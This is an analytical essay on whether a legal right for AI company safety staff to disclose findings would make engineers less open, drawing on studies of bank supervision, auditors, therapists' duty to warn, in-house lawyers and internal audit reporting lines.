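Prescott and Slivinski (2009) explain in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* that a supervisor can't see everything in a bank and relies partly on what the bank provides. A bank that reveals a weakness always has to deal with the supervisor's response, and also with the market's if the supervisor publishes. A healthy bank has little to fear from publication, but a bank in trouble may decide to hold back "precisely when the supervisor most needs the information". Because of this same selection problem, the supervisor has to accept worse information or spend more on finding things out.

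Prescott also showed that letting banks publish their own ratings has the same effect as requiring supervisors to do it. If nobody can forge a rating, the best banks publish, because investors would otherwise lump them in with weaker ones. Investors then think less of the banks that stayed silent, so the strongest of those publish too. This continues until every bank has published except perhaps the weakest, whose silence reveals its poor rating. On this argument, keeping ratings secret requires the law to stop both banks and supervisors from releasing them, as American law does. Voluntary disclosure could have the same effect in an AI company that let product teams announce clean safety reviews. Outsiders would soon become suspicious of a launch without an announcement, and a team that expected a poor review would have a reason to hide problems from the reviewers, even if no safety tester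 leaked anything.

Prescott compares secrecy with certain publication, so q in the inequality rises from about zero to 100%. An engineer faces a smaller increase, because safety staff with a right to disclose would probably use it rarely. If that right raised q to 5%, the expected loss would be a twentieth of that from routine publication, given the same possible loss.

Prescott's case does not cover every examination either. In 2009 the government tested whether the 19 largest American banks could survive a severe recession, and published the results. Prescott and Slivinski thought this sensible because the tests were meant to restore confidence, and secret tests could not do that. Congress later required such stress test results to be published, while routine ratings stayed confidential. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, point out that publication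 also puts pressure on supervisors, because outsiders can judge whether the tests are credible and how supervisors deal with a bank that fails one. Safety staff who know that outsiders may read their work might likewise be slower to give in over a launch date.

### Secrecy and leniency

Supervisors often respond to a bank's weakness in ways that everyone can see, such as making it raise capital or limit its dividends. Prescott's model assumes that the supervisor's interventions stay secret. Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, changed that assumption and found that confidentiality then has a drawback.

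In Berlin's model, a bank knows whether it is strong or weak and reports one or the other to the regulator. A weak bank should raise expensive new capital, so it is tempted to call itself strong. The regulator checks any bank that claims to be strong and catches a liar with probability m. The harshest penalty for lying is having to raise the capital the bank should have raised anyway. If the check finds nothing, the regulator treats the bank as strong. A weak bank therefore confesses only if confessing gives it at least as good a chance of escaping the requirement as lying does.

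Suppose the regulator never makes a strong bank raise capital and catches 70% of liars. A weak bank that lies escapes 30% of the time, so the regulator has to let off at least 30% of the weak banks that confess. Investors know that some banks without new capital are weak ones the regulator has spared, so they charge more to lend without insurance. If the regulator publishes everything, it gives up on getting weak banks to confess. It then has to spend more on checking and makes some banks hold more capital than they need. Berlin finds that publication is more likely to be the better policy when the regulator's checks are inaccurate, because getting weak banks to confess then requires a lot of leniency.

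A delayed launch is visible in the same way. If a team caught hiding a problem faces only the delay it would have faced for admitting it, the team may as well hide it, however discreet the safety staff are. To hear about such problems, the company has to treat teams that come forward more leniently, or punish hiding a problem more severely than it treats the problem itself. Some of the openness that Achiam attributed to trust in safety staff's discretion may have come from an expectation that they would be lenient.

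Berlin calls the limits on penalties essential to his results. If regulators could punish liars very heavily, banks would tell the truth at almost no cost and confidentiality would always be best. Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt drew the opposite lesson in *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). They noted that the banks in Prescott's analysis have a motive to deceive supervisors even when nothing becomes public, so supervisors need penalties in any case. They also objected that Prescott counts no benefit from publication. If publication helps investors discipline banks, they argued, regulators should publish and also raise the penalties for deceiving supervisors.

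The choice between secrecy and publication depends mainly on what outsiders would do with the information. Heavy penalties and secrecy are enough if outsiders can do nothing useful with it, but publication is worth some loss of candour if they can press a bank to change when its supervisor has failed to make it do so. Mehran and Spatt gave reasons to doubt that supervisors act on what they learn. Examiners told them that fear of being wrong delayed downgrades of banks plainly in poor condition by several quarters or longer. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had struggled to do their job for more than 18 months before the bank collapsed in 2023. Mehran and Spatt concede, however, that publishing the supervisors' ratings of that bank would probably not have helped, because the ratings were of such poor quality.

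Mehran and Spatt also doubted that publicity does as much damage as bankers and supervisors expect. A 2024 leak revealed that a federal regulator had rated 11 of 22 large banks only "fair" on operational risk and governance, and no bank run followed. The estimate of L that an engineer acts on may likewise be far too high. But the banks' creditors may also have stayed calm because so many banks shared the same mediocre rating, which would not be true for a single AI team named in a newspaper.

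### Rewards for the person who knows

Other models cover how employers act when their employees may report them, which is closer to the situation Achiam had in mind. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes one by a researcher named Zheng. At moderate rewards, managers share information, and employees correct defects or occasionally report misconduct to a regulator. When rewards become too large, employees who learn of a problem are more likely to report it than to fix it. Managers expect this and restrict access to information, so fewer people can fix problems. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, applies the same logic to hiring. In that model, an employer may refuse to hire a productive worker who might report a violation, and larger rewards make this more common.

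Both models are theoretical, and in both, large rewards cause the problem. A right to disclose that only protects people from punishment gives them no reason to prefer reporting a problem to fixing it. Protection still makes reporting less risky, so it should push managers in the same direction as a reward would, but Zheng's result suggests that a modest push may not change what they share. De Mot's result points to a form of withholding that wouldn't show up in meetings or documents. A company that fears disclosure could keep its safety team small, or fill it with people who seem unlikely to speak.

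### Repeated dealings, shared knowledge and records

Safety staff and engineers deal with each other many times, which changes the values in the inequality. A tester who sends a minor finding to a regulator may hear nothing more from the engineer involved. Most testers would rather keep their access, so q should stay low for ordinary findings even when the law fully protects disclosure. This restraint weakens as findings get worse, because a tester who expects a catastrophe has little reason to protect future access. A tester about to leave the company has none to protect. Repeated dealings therefore encourage openness about ordinary findings much more than about the gravest ones.

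A bad result is harder to hide when more people know about it. If eight people know and each independently has a 10% chance of mentioning it to the safety team, the chance that at least one of them does is 57%. With the earlier penalty of 20, the expected penalty for hiding the result is then more than 11, compared with 4 when the chance of discovery was 20%.

But people who work together don't decide independently, especially when they would all share the blame. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models this problem in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, colleagues don't back the person who reports a violation if the report would implicate enough of them and the violation isn't serious enough for outsiders to verify easily. The more power managers have over careers, the less shared blame it takes to prevent that support. Legal protection for the whistleblower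 doesn't change this threshold, because it reduces only the punishment the whistleblower risks.

Colleagues in the model behave the same way whether or not the law protects the whistleblower, because protection in the model affects only the whistleblower's own decision to report. This result is therefore not evidence against Achiam, where engineers expect a protected tester to be more likely to speak, so they hold back in advance. The model is more useful as a warning about relying on the other seven people in the room. A law that protects safety staff but not engineers does little to make any of those seven talk.

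The engineer's position is weaker still if the company's systems log every test automatically and the safety team has guaranteed access to the logs, because the engineer then can't choose whether to disclose a test. The company can still choose which tests to run, though, and *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) shows how access can affect that choice.

In their example, a bank may invest $1 in a project that returns either $2 or nothing. Four situations are equally likely, with chances of success of 10%, 40%, 40% and 80%. The project is worth doing only in the 80% situation. The bank would also like to go ahead in one of the 40% situations, because its lenders would bear much of the loss if the project failed. It can build a detailed risk model that identifies the situation exactly, or a crude one that can only distinguish the 10% situation from the other three.

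If the regulator sees everything, the detailed model lets the bank invest only in the best situation, for an expected gain to shareholders of 15 cents. The crude model raises that gain to 18.5 cents, because when it rules out the 10% situation, the project looks worthwhile on average and the regulator approves it. The bank therefore builds only the crude model, and nobody learns what the detailed one would have shown. If the regulator promises not to look beyond what the bank shows it, the bank builds both models, shows the regulator the crude one, and uses the detailed one to avoid a bad investment that neither of them wants. The project's expected value to everyone together then rises from 5 cents to 10, which is a better result for the regulator.

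The conclusion reverses if the bank owes 80 cents instead of $1. Its lenders then bear less of the loss, and it builds the detailed model even though the regulator will see it. More generally, Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when the bank gains either a great deal or very little from the information, and that less monitoring is better only in between. A bank that gains a great deal produces the information regardless. If it gains very little, the regulator would have to look away so often that it would learn almost nothing.

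An AI company will measure how well a model writes code regardless of who can see the results, because it needs to know what it is selling. It may have less use for a test of whether the model can help someone make a weapon, and a product team might choose not to run that test if it expects the safety team to see the result. The bank in the example can avoid a test in this way because the regulator can't tell it which risk model to build. An AI company's framework can name the tests that every model must undergo before release, and a missing test is much easier to notice than a missing result.

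## What people tell auditors, lawyers and therapists who may disclose

Economic models of banks and boards assume that people weigh the risk of exposure before they speak. Researchers have studied whether managers do this with their auditors, patients with their therapists and clients with their lawyers. Most of the studies concern a duty to disclose or a court's power to force disclosure, and only a few concern a right to disclose. Joshua Achiam predicts that product staff would shut out safety staff who had such a right. People will disclose far more often when they have a duty to than when they only have a right, so finding that a duty reduces candour would only weakly support his prediction. He would probably be wrong if even a duty did not reduce candour.

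### Auditors who must publish

Public companies hire outside auditors to check their accounts. Many figures in those accounts are estimates, such as how much of the money customers owe will never be paid, and auditors often need managers to explain their reasoning. When American regulators were considering whether auditors should publish more about such matters, Cade and Hodge (2014) tested whether managers would become less open in *The Effect of Expanding the Audit Report on Managers’ Communication Openness*. Participants in their experiment took the role of managers and decided how much private information about their accounting choices to share with the auditor.

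Participants shared less when the auditor had to discuss their key estimates in public than when the auditor had no such duty. Requiring the auditor to publish only details of the audit procedures did not have the same effect, particularly when participants trusted the auditor.

Because the researchers set the reporting rules, they could separate the effect of disclosure from other reasons managers are wary of an auditor. But publication was certain whenever the rule applied, as in Prescott's model of bank supervision, so q, the chance of disclosure in the sharing inequality, was far higher than it would be for an engineer. The auditor was also an outsider writing for investors. The experiment supports Achiam's assumption that the prospect of publicity makes people at work less open, but it doesn't show that a small chance of publicity would be enough.

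The result on procedures may be more useful to an AI company. Managers seem to have minded having their own choices exposed more than having the auditor publish something. A safety team might therefore be able to publish which tests it ran, and how, without making engineers much more guarded, though outsiders would learn less from this than from the test results.

American auditors now have to publish "critical audit matters", the parts of an audit that required especially difficult judgements. *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters* reports that companies significantly changed the footnotes these disclosures referred to. Managers apparently expected scrutiny and rewrote their public explanations. The study also found that, on average, investors learned nothing new from the auditors' disclosures. Perhaps the companies had already revealed the information themselves,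 or perhaps auditors included only what was already widely known.

This suggests a response that Achiam left out, although it doesn't reveal what managers told auditors in private. Someone who expects a checker to publish can publish first to try to control how the findings are presented. A product team that expected the safety team to disclose a model's weakness might describe it first in its own words, and outsiders would then learn more than they otherwise would.

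### Choosing a milder auditor

Managers who dislike an auditor's candour can also replace the auditor. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of all but the smaller public companies must report any material weakness in the company's internal controls. A material weakness is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent or catch a serious error in the accounts. Reporting one makes the company look bad and can raise its borrowing costs. It should not harm the auditor's reputation, since it shows that the auditor looked carefully.

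In *Don't make me look bad*, Cowle and Rowe (2019) used this difference to examine whether companies avoid auditors who criticise their clients. They compared the number of weaknesses each local office of an audit firm reported with the office's growth over the following year. They excluded clients that left after a bad report, so that the result would reflect how other companies reacted. Each additional reported weakness was associated with 2.2% lower growth in clients and 6.1% lower growth in fees. *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*, from the CSU College of Business, gives the figures in the final version of the study as 2.8% for clients and 4.2% for fees.

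The penalty lasted two years and was larger when the criticised company was large or the weakness was severe. Strict auditors who then reported fewer weaknesses recovered some of their lost growth.

Strictness was not randomly assigned to these offices, so another factor, such as a weak local economy, might cause both more control failures and fewer new clients. But the movement of clients between offices is harder to explain this way. Cowle and Rowe found that clients leaving offices with many adverse reports tended to move to offices with few, and that companies at greater risk of an adverse report avoided strict auditors. The clients of strict offices became less risky on average. A strict auditor may therefore end up with the clients that have the least to hide, much as a feared safety team might hear only about minor findings.

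Auditors also report fewer weaknesses than they once did. Adverse reports fell from 15.88% of opinions on internal controls after the Act came into force to 4.87% in 2018. Companies may have improved their controls, but Cowle and Rowe think the fall may be partly because companies avoid strict auditors.

A product team can't replace its company's safety team with a more lenient one. The parallel is closer for outside organisations that test AI models, because a developer can usually choose among them. An organisation known for publishing unfavourable results might receive fewer invitations, even from developers it had never criticised. Within a company, an engineer can often choose which member of the safety team to ask for advice. If one member has a reputation for going to the authorities, colleagues could take their questions to another, and the team would lose less information than that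 member did.

### Whether people know the rule

Therapy makes it easier to separate the fear of disclosure from the fear of interference, because a therapist can't delay a launch. *The Privilege Study* (Shuman and Weiner, 1982) made use of a 1979 change in Texas law that gave patients a privilege, which is a right to stop a therapist from testifying in court about what they said. Supporters of such laws argued that patients would not speak frankly without one. Shuman, a lawyer, and Weiner, a psychiatrist, surveyed 121 adults taking evening classes, 79 patients, 84 psychiatrists and 48 judges.

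The students said whether they would tell a therapist about each of eight subjects if it were important to their problem. They answered first with no mention of the law, then assuming that a privilege applied, and finally assuming that a court could force the therapist to talk.

| Subject | Law not mentioned | Privilege | No privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 86% | 86% | 49% |
| Failure at work | 89% | 84% | 48% |
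| Physical violence | 86% | 83% | 57% |
| Theft | 79% | 77% | 57% |
| Cheating on income tax | 79% | 76% | 59% |
| Other sexual acts | 74% | 70% | 54% |
| Sexual fantasies | 73% | 67% | 55% |
| Masturbation | 69% | 61% | 51% |
| Average | 79% | 76% | 53% |

Promising the students protection did not make them more open, but mentioning possible exposure made them much less open. Shuman and Weiner emphasised that willingness to talk fell most for subjects with legal consequences, such as speeding and violence. In their figures, willingness to discuss failure at work fell by 36 percentage points, almost as much as for speeding, although failing at work is not normally a crime. Of the subjects listed, failure at work is the most similar to an engineer's bad test result.

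The effect is large. If colleagues' sharing falls from 76% to 53%, a company that acted on 30% of the problems its safety team heard about would have to act on about 43% to deal with as many problems as before. But the students were answering about imagined conversations. The same students answered under all three conditions, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for.

Only 27% of the patients thought that a law prevented their psychiatrist from telling a court what they said. When asked what they relied on to keep their conversations private, 96% named the psychiatrist's ethics and 12% named a law. Professionals also knew little about the law. Over half of the psychiatrists were unaware of the Texas privilege, and one criminal court judge first read the statute during the interview.

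About 40% of the patients had withheld something from their psychiatrist. Of the withheld items, about 70% concerned sex, 9% thoughts of violence and 4% possible crimes. Shuman and Weiner concluded that patients mostly feared what the psychiatrist would think of them. In an AI company, the equivalent is the engineer's embarrassment in front of a safety tester, which would exist even if the tester could never tell anyone else.

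The sample probably understates the fear of disclosure. Psychiatrists handed out the questionnaires, half of the patients did not return them, and those who did had been in therapy for a median of three years. People who had avoided therapy for fear of exposure could not take part. Insurance claims offer a partial check on this. Blue Cross/Blue Shield of Texas received 10,829 claims for first psychiatric interviews in 1977, 8,560 in 1978 and 9,682 in 1980, the first full year of the privilege. These figures show no clear surge, but few people had heard of the law, so it could hardly have caused one.

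*Privilege a comparative study* supports the same conclusion. It surveyed psychiatrists and patients in Texas and in two states without a privilege law, South Carolina and West Virginia. It found little difference in how patients and psychiatrists communicated, and again most patients relied more on their doctor's ethics than on the law.

A right to disclose can make colleagues more guarded only if they know about it, and at an AI company many will. The signatories of the 2024 letter made their case in public, and a company that meets SB 53's notice requirement by displaying the notice at work informs its engineers as well as its safety staff. Engineers will therefore probably behave more like the students than the patients, at least soon after a new right has been in the news. An engineer who has worked with the same tester for years without incident may come to rely on the tester's character,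 as the patients did with their therapists.

How a company describes the right could matter too. Shuman and Weiner recount a 1978 experiment in which Singer interviewed people about sensitive subjects. A third were promised absolute confidentiality, a third were given a qualified promise, and the rest were told nothing about confidentiality. Overall, the promises made no significant difference to response rates. But when asked whether they had ever smoked marijuana more than three times a week, 3.1% of those given the absolute promise did not answer, compared with 7.5% of those told nothing and 10.6% of those given the qualified promise.

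A qualified promise may have reminded people of a risk they would otherwise have ignored. This is a small difference on one question, so it would be unwise to base a policy on it. Still, safety staff who begin every conversation by explaining when they might go to the authorities could be told less than staff who don't. But if staff don't explain this, a colleague who learns of the exception only when a tester uses it has good reason to feel deceived.

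### Therapists who must warn

In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had Poddar detained, but a supervisor released him, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar then killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist who finds that a patient seriously threatens someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. Many states adopted similar rules, often requiring therapists to warn the victim or the police. *No duty to warn in California* explains that California now imposes only a duty to protect, so a therapist there can choose ways other than a warning to keep the victim safe.

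Psychotherapists predicted that the ruling would destroy patients' trust. A year later the *Stanford Law Review* surveyed 1,272 Californian psychologists and psychiatrists, whose answers Shuman and Weiner summarise. About 79% believed that patients would feel inhibited if they knew that confidentiality had limits, but far fewer had seen this happen. Nearly a quarter had noticed patients becoming reluctant to discuss violence after learning that the therapist might have to disclose it. A quarter said they had lost patients who feared a breach of confidentiality. Those therapists lost a median of three patients, and the therapists in the survey treated an average of 240 people a year.

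The losses look small, but they may have included the most dangerous patients, whom the ruling was about. The numbers also come from therapists, who disliked the ruling and had a reason to exaggerate the damage. Forty of the 79 Dallas psychiatrists who answered the question had warned somebody outside the treatment that a patient might harm them. Sixteen said the warning had affected the therapy, with results ranging from relief to violence, and only four said a patient had left early.

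Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, looked for the effect in homicide rates. If patients hid violent thoughts or avoided therapy, some might commit killings that treatment would have prevented. American states adopted their laws in different years, so Edwards could compare homicides in each state before and after its law, using data from 1981 to 2003. Edwards adjusted for national trends and for state differences in factors such as unemployment, drug use and police spending.

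Most states with a law imposed a duty on therapists, who were liable if they failed to act on a credible threat. Eleven had a discretionary law, which allowed therapists to break confidence over a serious threat but did not require them to. This is a right to disclose, much like the one the AI employees asked for.

Mandatory duty-to-warn laws were associated with a rise in homicides of about 5%. Edwards (2014), the version published in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, reports this as an increase of 0.4 in the homicide rate. The estimate grew by around seven percentage points when killings by strangers were excluded, which makes sense because the laws apply only when a therapist can identify the likely victim. Edwards found almost no sign of an effect on manslaughter, which people rarely plan and so could rarely discuss in therapy beforehand. The laws also did not explain changes in car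 theft, larceny or robbery. These checks make it less likely that the laws just coincided with a general rise in crime.

Discretionary laws had no statistically significant effect on homicides, and some of the estimates pointed to fewer homicides. Edwards suggested that therapists who are free to choose may be good at telling real threats from idle talk, but acknowledged that the estimates were too imprecise to interpret. Oregon and the District of Columbia had adopted their discretionary laws before the data begin, so they added nothing to the comparison. The study gives no reason to think that a right to disclose does the same harm as a duty, but it can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

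The result for mandatory laws also needs some caution. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, homicides by this group would have to rise by about 50% to raise the total by 5%. The affected group may be larger, since the laws could also discourage people from starting therapy, but this is still a very big effect for a rule about therapists' disclosures. The method can also distort the estimate if a law's effect grows over time, because it uses states that adopted a law early as part of the comparison for states that adopted one later.

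Even if the 5% figure is right, patients' silence may explain only part of it. A therapist who could be sued for failing to warn has a reason to turn dangerous patients away or avoid asking about violence. Edwards did not try to separate these responses from patients' withholding. The distinction matters for AI companies because a safety tester with a duty to disclose dangerous results might prefer not to know about them. A right to disclose creates no liability for failing to warn, so it gives the tester no legal reason to avoid finding out.

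### In-house lawyers and accountants

In-house lawyers resemble safety staff more closely than therapists do. They work for the company, depend on colleagues for information, and sometimes learn things that could stop a project. They have also long argued that people will confide in them only if they keep secrets.

The legal scholar Fred Zacharias tested that tradition by surveying lawyers and clients for *Rethinking Confidentiality* (1989). The results suggested that lawyers were wrong to assume clients would stop sharing confidential information if they understood the exceptions to confidentiality. Lawyers often said little about those exceptions, and 22.6% almost never told clients about confidentiality at all. Among the clients, 72.9% said their first lawyer had not mentioned confidentiality, and 42.4% believed a lawyer's duty of confidentiality was absolute. The sample was small and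 homogeneous, but the clients, like the patients in Dallas, seem to have spoken freely without knowing the rule that applied to them.

The dispute about in-house lawyers closely resembles the one at OpenAI. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the law professor Sung Hui Kim proposed that independent directors oversee a company's legal department, that its lawyers have whistleblower protection, and that companies limit how much of the lawyers' pay came as shares. Lawrence Hamermesh, another law professor, replied in 2012 that managers would stop confiding in a general counsel they saw as a "cop". Kim (2016), in *Inside Lawyers*, answered that Hamermesh had offered no evidence for this, but conceded that little data was available.

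Hamermesh mainly objected to the change in who supervised the lawyers, and he said explicitly that he was not making a claim about reduced confidentiality. His prediction therefore only weakly supports Achiam's, even though the two sound alike. Kim's reply is more relevant because it covers how a lawyer learns of wrongdoing.

A general counsel may learn of wrongdoing from the wrongdoers or from somebody else, and in either case through informal conversation or through formal channels such as reports and files. Kim argues that critics of reform worry almost entirely about one of these four routes, informal conversation with the wrongdoers, which may not be a general counsel's main source. Judging a reform would require adding up its effects on all four routes and weighing any loss of information against the lawyers' greater willingness to act.

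General Motors installed a faulty ignition switch that caused cars to stall and disabled their airbags. By October 2015 the company's compensation scheme had attributed 124 deaths to it. GM's lawyers knew from press coverage in 2005 that the cars could stall while moving. In 2007 a police report that correctly linked the switch to an airbag failure entered the legal department's files, although nobody working on the cars reported knowing of it before 2014. In 2010 outside lawyers warned that GM's inaction might count as "egregious conduct". The lawyers did not need a manager to confess to them to learn any of this. Under a written policy, they should have brought serious safety problems to the general counsel, but he did not hear of a possible recall until December 2013.

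Kim's argument helps safety staff less than it helps lawyers. If safety staff were excluded from meetings, as Achiam predicted, they would lose informal conversation with every innocent engineer there, as well as with anyone who had something to hide. Formal channels would remain, but the only sign of a new danger in a model may be a worried remark at a meeting, weeks before anyone writes it down.

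Kim makes another point that does carry over. An in-house lawyer represents the company, so the company decides whether to keep a manager's admission secret. The lawyer can't honestly promise the manager confidentiality and may have to testify against them. If managers confide in these lawyers as readily as Hamermesh believed, they must be doing so without any guarantee of secrecy.

Lawyers and auditors have also rarely used their power to report. Since 2002, lawyers who represent companies before the SEC have been free to tell it about serious violations that a company fails to correct. According to Kim, no lawyer had reportedly done so by 2016. Auditors have had a duty to report uncorrected violations to the SEC since 1995. They made 29 reports up to 2003, or roughly three a year among almost 12,000 public companies. Kim attributes lawyers' reluctance largely to working inside an organisation,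 where they are expected to obey their superiors and get along with the team.

A manager who knew these figures would conclude that q was close to zero and would have little reason to hide anything on that account. Someone who agreed with Achiam could object that the lawyers had nothing to report because managers had already stopped telling them things. The GM case makes this objection less convincing, since GM's lawyers had plenty of information and stayed quiet even within the company. But the figures can't settle the matter, because they cover only reports, not what managers held back.

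Safety staff may also turn out to be less reticent than lawyers, and colleagues who remember the 2024 letter will put q higher.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes an ethics code used in many countries, first proposed that accountants should have a duty to disclose certain suspected illegal acts to an authority. Of 73 responses, 54 did not support the proposal. The board instead adopted a right to disclose, which took effect in July 2017 under the name NOCLAR (non-compliance with laws and regulations). An accountant who uses this right in good faith does not breach the code's duty of confidentiality. The right covers company accountants as well as outside auditors, so some people who hold it are in nearly the same position as safety staff.

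The 54 responses show how unpopular a duty to disclose was, and the profession accepted a right to disclose much more easily. The responses are a poor measure of how candid people are with accountants, because an accountant may oppose a duty for fear of being sued or losing clients. Comparing what colleagues told in-house accountants before and after July 2017 would be more informative.

### How much weight each study can bear

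The studies that best isolate the effect of disclosure tend to examine situations least like a safety team's. This table ranks the studies by how much they should influence a judgement about Achiam's prediction.

| Evidence | How well it isolates disclosure | How near it comes to a safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Cade and Hodge: managers and auditors | Well, because the researchers set the reporting rule | Fairly near, but an outsider had a duty to publish |
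| Edwards: states that let therapists warn | Moderately, but the estimates are imprecise | A true right to disclose, in a distant setting |
| Shuman and Weiner: students and therapists | Fairly well, but only in imagined conversations | Distant, and a court would force the disclosure |
| Cowle and Rowe: companies and strict auditors | Poorly, because strict offices may differ in other ways | Near for outside testers of AI models, less so for staff |
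| Kim: in-house lawyers | Hardly at all, because nobody measured candour | Very near, since these are employees with a right to report |

Cade and Hodge come first because they changed only the reporting rule and studied people in a business setting. The discretionary laws rank above the students' answers, despite their imprecision, because they are the only case here in which someone measured the real-life consequences of a right. Someone who thinks colleagues respond mainly to what they have just been told might reasonably reverse that order.

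The experiment and the students' answers are strong evidence that people say less when they expect disclosure. It is much less clear how likely disclosure must be before they do so. A variation on Cade and Hodge's experiment could test this by having participants face a checker who publishes in one case out of 100, one in 20 or one in two, and recording which findings they keep back at each level. If people held back the gravest findings even at one in 100, Achiam's worry would look much more serious than it does now.

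## Whom auditors, risk officers and safety teams report to

When a colleague shares a bad result with someone in an oversight role, it still has to reach a person with the power to act on it. The reporting line largely determines who that is. It can also affect whether the colleague shares anything at all. Regardless of any right to disclose, an engineer may be more careful around a safety tester if the engineer knows that the safety team's reports go straight to the board instead of stopping with the head of engineering.

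### What a reporting line controls

The person an oversight role reports to controls its pay, budget and dismissal, and usually hears its findings first. An executive with control of the budget can leave posts empty until the auditors have no time for an awkward audit. Hearing the findings first lets the executive ask for changes before anyone else reads the report, or give the board a kinder account of the same facts before the report reaches it. The power to dismiss the head of audit can influence their work even if the executive never uses it, because they know they could be dismissed.

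Most companies give internal audit two reporting lines. The functional line covers approving the audit plan and budget and appointing the chief auditor. It usually runs to the audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the company's accounts and controls. The administrative line covers the department's daily operations and usually runs to an executive. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* gives figures from a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries.

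| Chief auditor answers to | Functional, worldwide | Administrative, worldwide | Functional, North America | Administrative, North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board or audit committee | 72% | 26% | 80% | 11% |
| Chief executive | 19% | 49% | 8% | 33% |
| Chief financial officer | 4% | 15% | 8% | 36% |
| Other executives or company lawyers | 5% | 10% | 4% | 19% |

The board's control is weaker in practice than the functional line suggests. Boards or their committees make the final decision on appointing the chief auditor in 65% of organisations but are responsible for evaluating the chief auditor's performance in only 49%. Among regions with large audit professions, North America is where the functional line most often runs to the board, yet management does the evaluation there in 61% of cases. An audit executive at a Zimbabwean gold company told Rittenberg that management usually writes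 the evaluation and the audit committee usually accepts it. A chief auditor in that position answers to the board for the audit plan, but much of their career depends on the executives.

A safety team that reports directly to the board may hear about fewer problems from colleagues, but its warnings don't pass through an executive who might stop them. Suppose a team reports to a product executive. Colleagues tell it about 90 of every 100 problems, and the executive stops a third of its warnings, so the board hears about 60. If the team reports to the board instead, warier colleagues mention only 75 problems, but the board hears about all 75. With these invented figures, the board hears about more problems through the direct line as long as colleagues share more than 60. This assumes that safety staff pass on everything they hear.

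### An experiment on reporting to the board

Regulators and professional bodies had long recommended that internal auditors report to the audit committee to protect their independence. According to *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010), nobody had systematically checked whether this worked. In the paper's experiment, 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud. The experiment compared auditors who reported to the committee with those who reported to management, at different levels of underlying risk.

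Auditors who reported to the audit committee rated fraud risk lower than those who reported to management. They also saw more personal threats in reporting a high rating to the committee, and Norman and colleagues conclude that these perceived threats led them to reduce their ratings. Breaking the assessment into separate parts, a technique intended to improve auditors' judgement, did not bring the expected benefits.

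A line to the board might have this effect because a warning can be riskier for the auditor when the recipient has more power to act on it. A manager who receives a high fraud rating can look into it quietly and tell the auditor if it was a mistake. An audit committee that receives the same rating will probably question the executives, and may bring in lawyers or the outside auditor. If the rating proves wrong, the auditor has embarrassed the executives in front of the people who can dismiss them, and those executives may still write the auditor's evaluation.

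A safety tester deciding whether to tell the board faces much the same choice as the engineer in the sharing inequality, except that the risk is a manager's anger rather than a newspaper story. A company's board can therefore hear very little even when its engineers share everything.

A lower rating isn't always worse. Auditors who risk little by raising an alarm may raise too many, and some of the high ratings sent to management may have been exaggerated. But fear for one's own position is a bad reason to lower a rating, and a board reading the rating can't tell how much fear affected it. The auditors were rating a case in an experiment and had no real executive to face afterwards, so the effect could be larger in a real company. It could also be smaller if the auditor knows and trusts the committee.

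In an Australian experiment described in *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam, 2009), a strong relationship with the audit committee made no difference to auditors' willingness to report to it. Rittenberg, however, describes a strong relationship between the chief auditor and the committee's chair as a key protection against pressure from management. Both could be right if a strong relationship helps auditors survive a dispute after they report something but has little influence on whether they report it.

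### Who puts pressure on internal auditors

*The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), a book by Patricia Miller, then a partner at Deloitte & Touche, and Larry Rittenberg, describes what happens to auditors who find something unwelcome. Miller and Rittenberg surveyed 494 chief auditors in North America, according to Journal of Accountancy's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015). Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 54.7% of them had been directed at least once to omit or change an important finding, 49.0% to stay out of a high-risk area, and 31.5% to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person.

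Rittenberg told reporters that the pressure on chief auditors came from all parts of the organisation, including chief executives and operational managers, with no single function standing out. Some chief auditors had faced company lawyers who wanted to protect an executive. Others felt pressure to keep a finding from certain people so that those people could later deny knowing about it. In slides based on the research, Miller mentions a chief executive who refused to meet the chief auditor for this reason, on a lawyer's advice. Another executive swayed the conclusion by giving the chief executive and the board a version of events before the auditor could present the results.

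The larger 2015 survey asked auditors who had felt such pressure where it came from. They could name more than one source.

| Source of pressure | Chief auditors | Audit staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 38% | 15% |
| Operations management | 25% | 21% |
| Chief financial officer | 24% | 11% |
| Board of directors | 12% | 7% |
| Internal audit department | 9% | 44% |
| Audit committee | 6% | 5% |

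In this table, the pressure on chief auditors comes most often from the chief executive, the chief financial officer and operations management. Most chief auditors report administratively to the chief executive or the chief financial officer. Boards and audit committees apply pressure less often. Rittenberg writes that some audit committees did not want to hear bad news and that the chief executive dominated others that were independent on paper.

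Ordinary audit staff most often named their own department as the source of pressure to change findings. Some of this may be normal editing, because an inexperienced auditor can raise a trivial issue or explain a serious one badly. But a chief auditor under pressure from a chief executive also has a reason to soften a report before it leaves the department. A safety tester at an AI company also reports first to the head of the safety team. Even if that head reports directly to the board, the board won't receive a finding from the head that the head has already removed.

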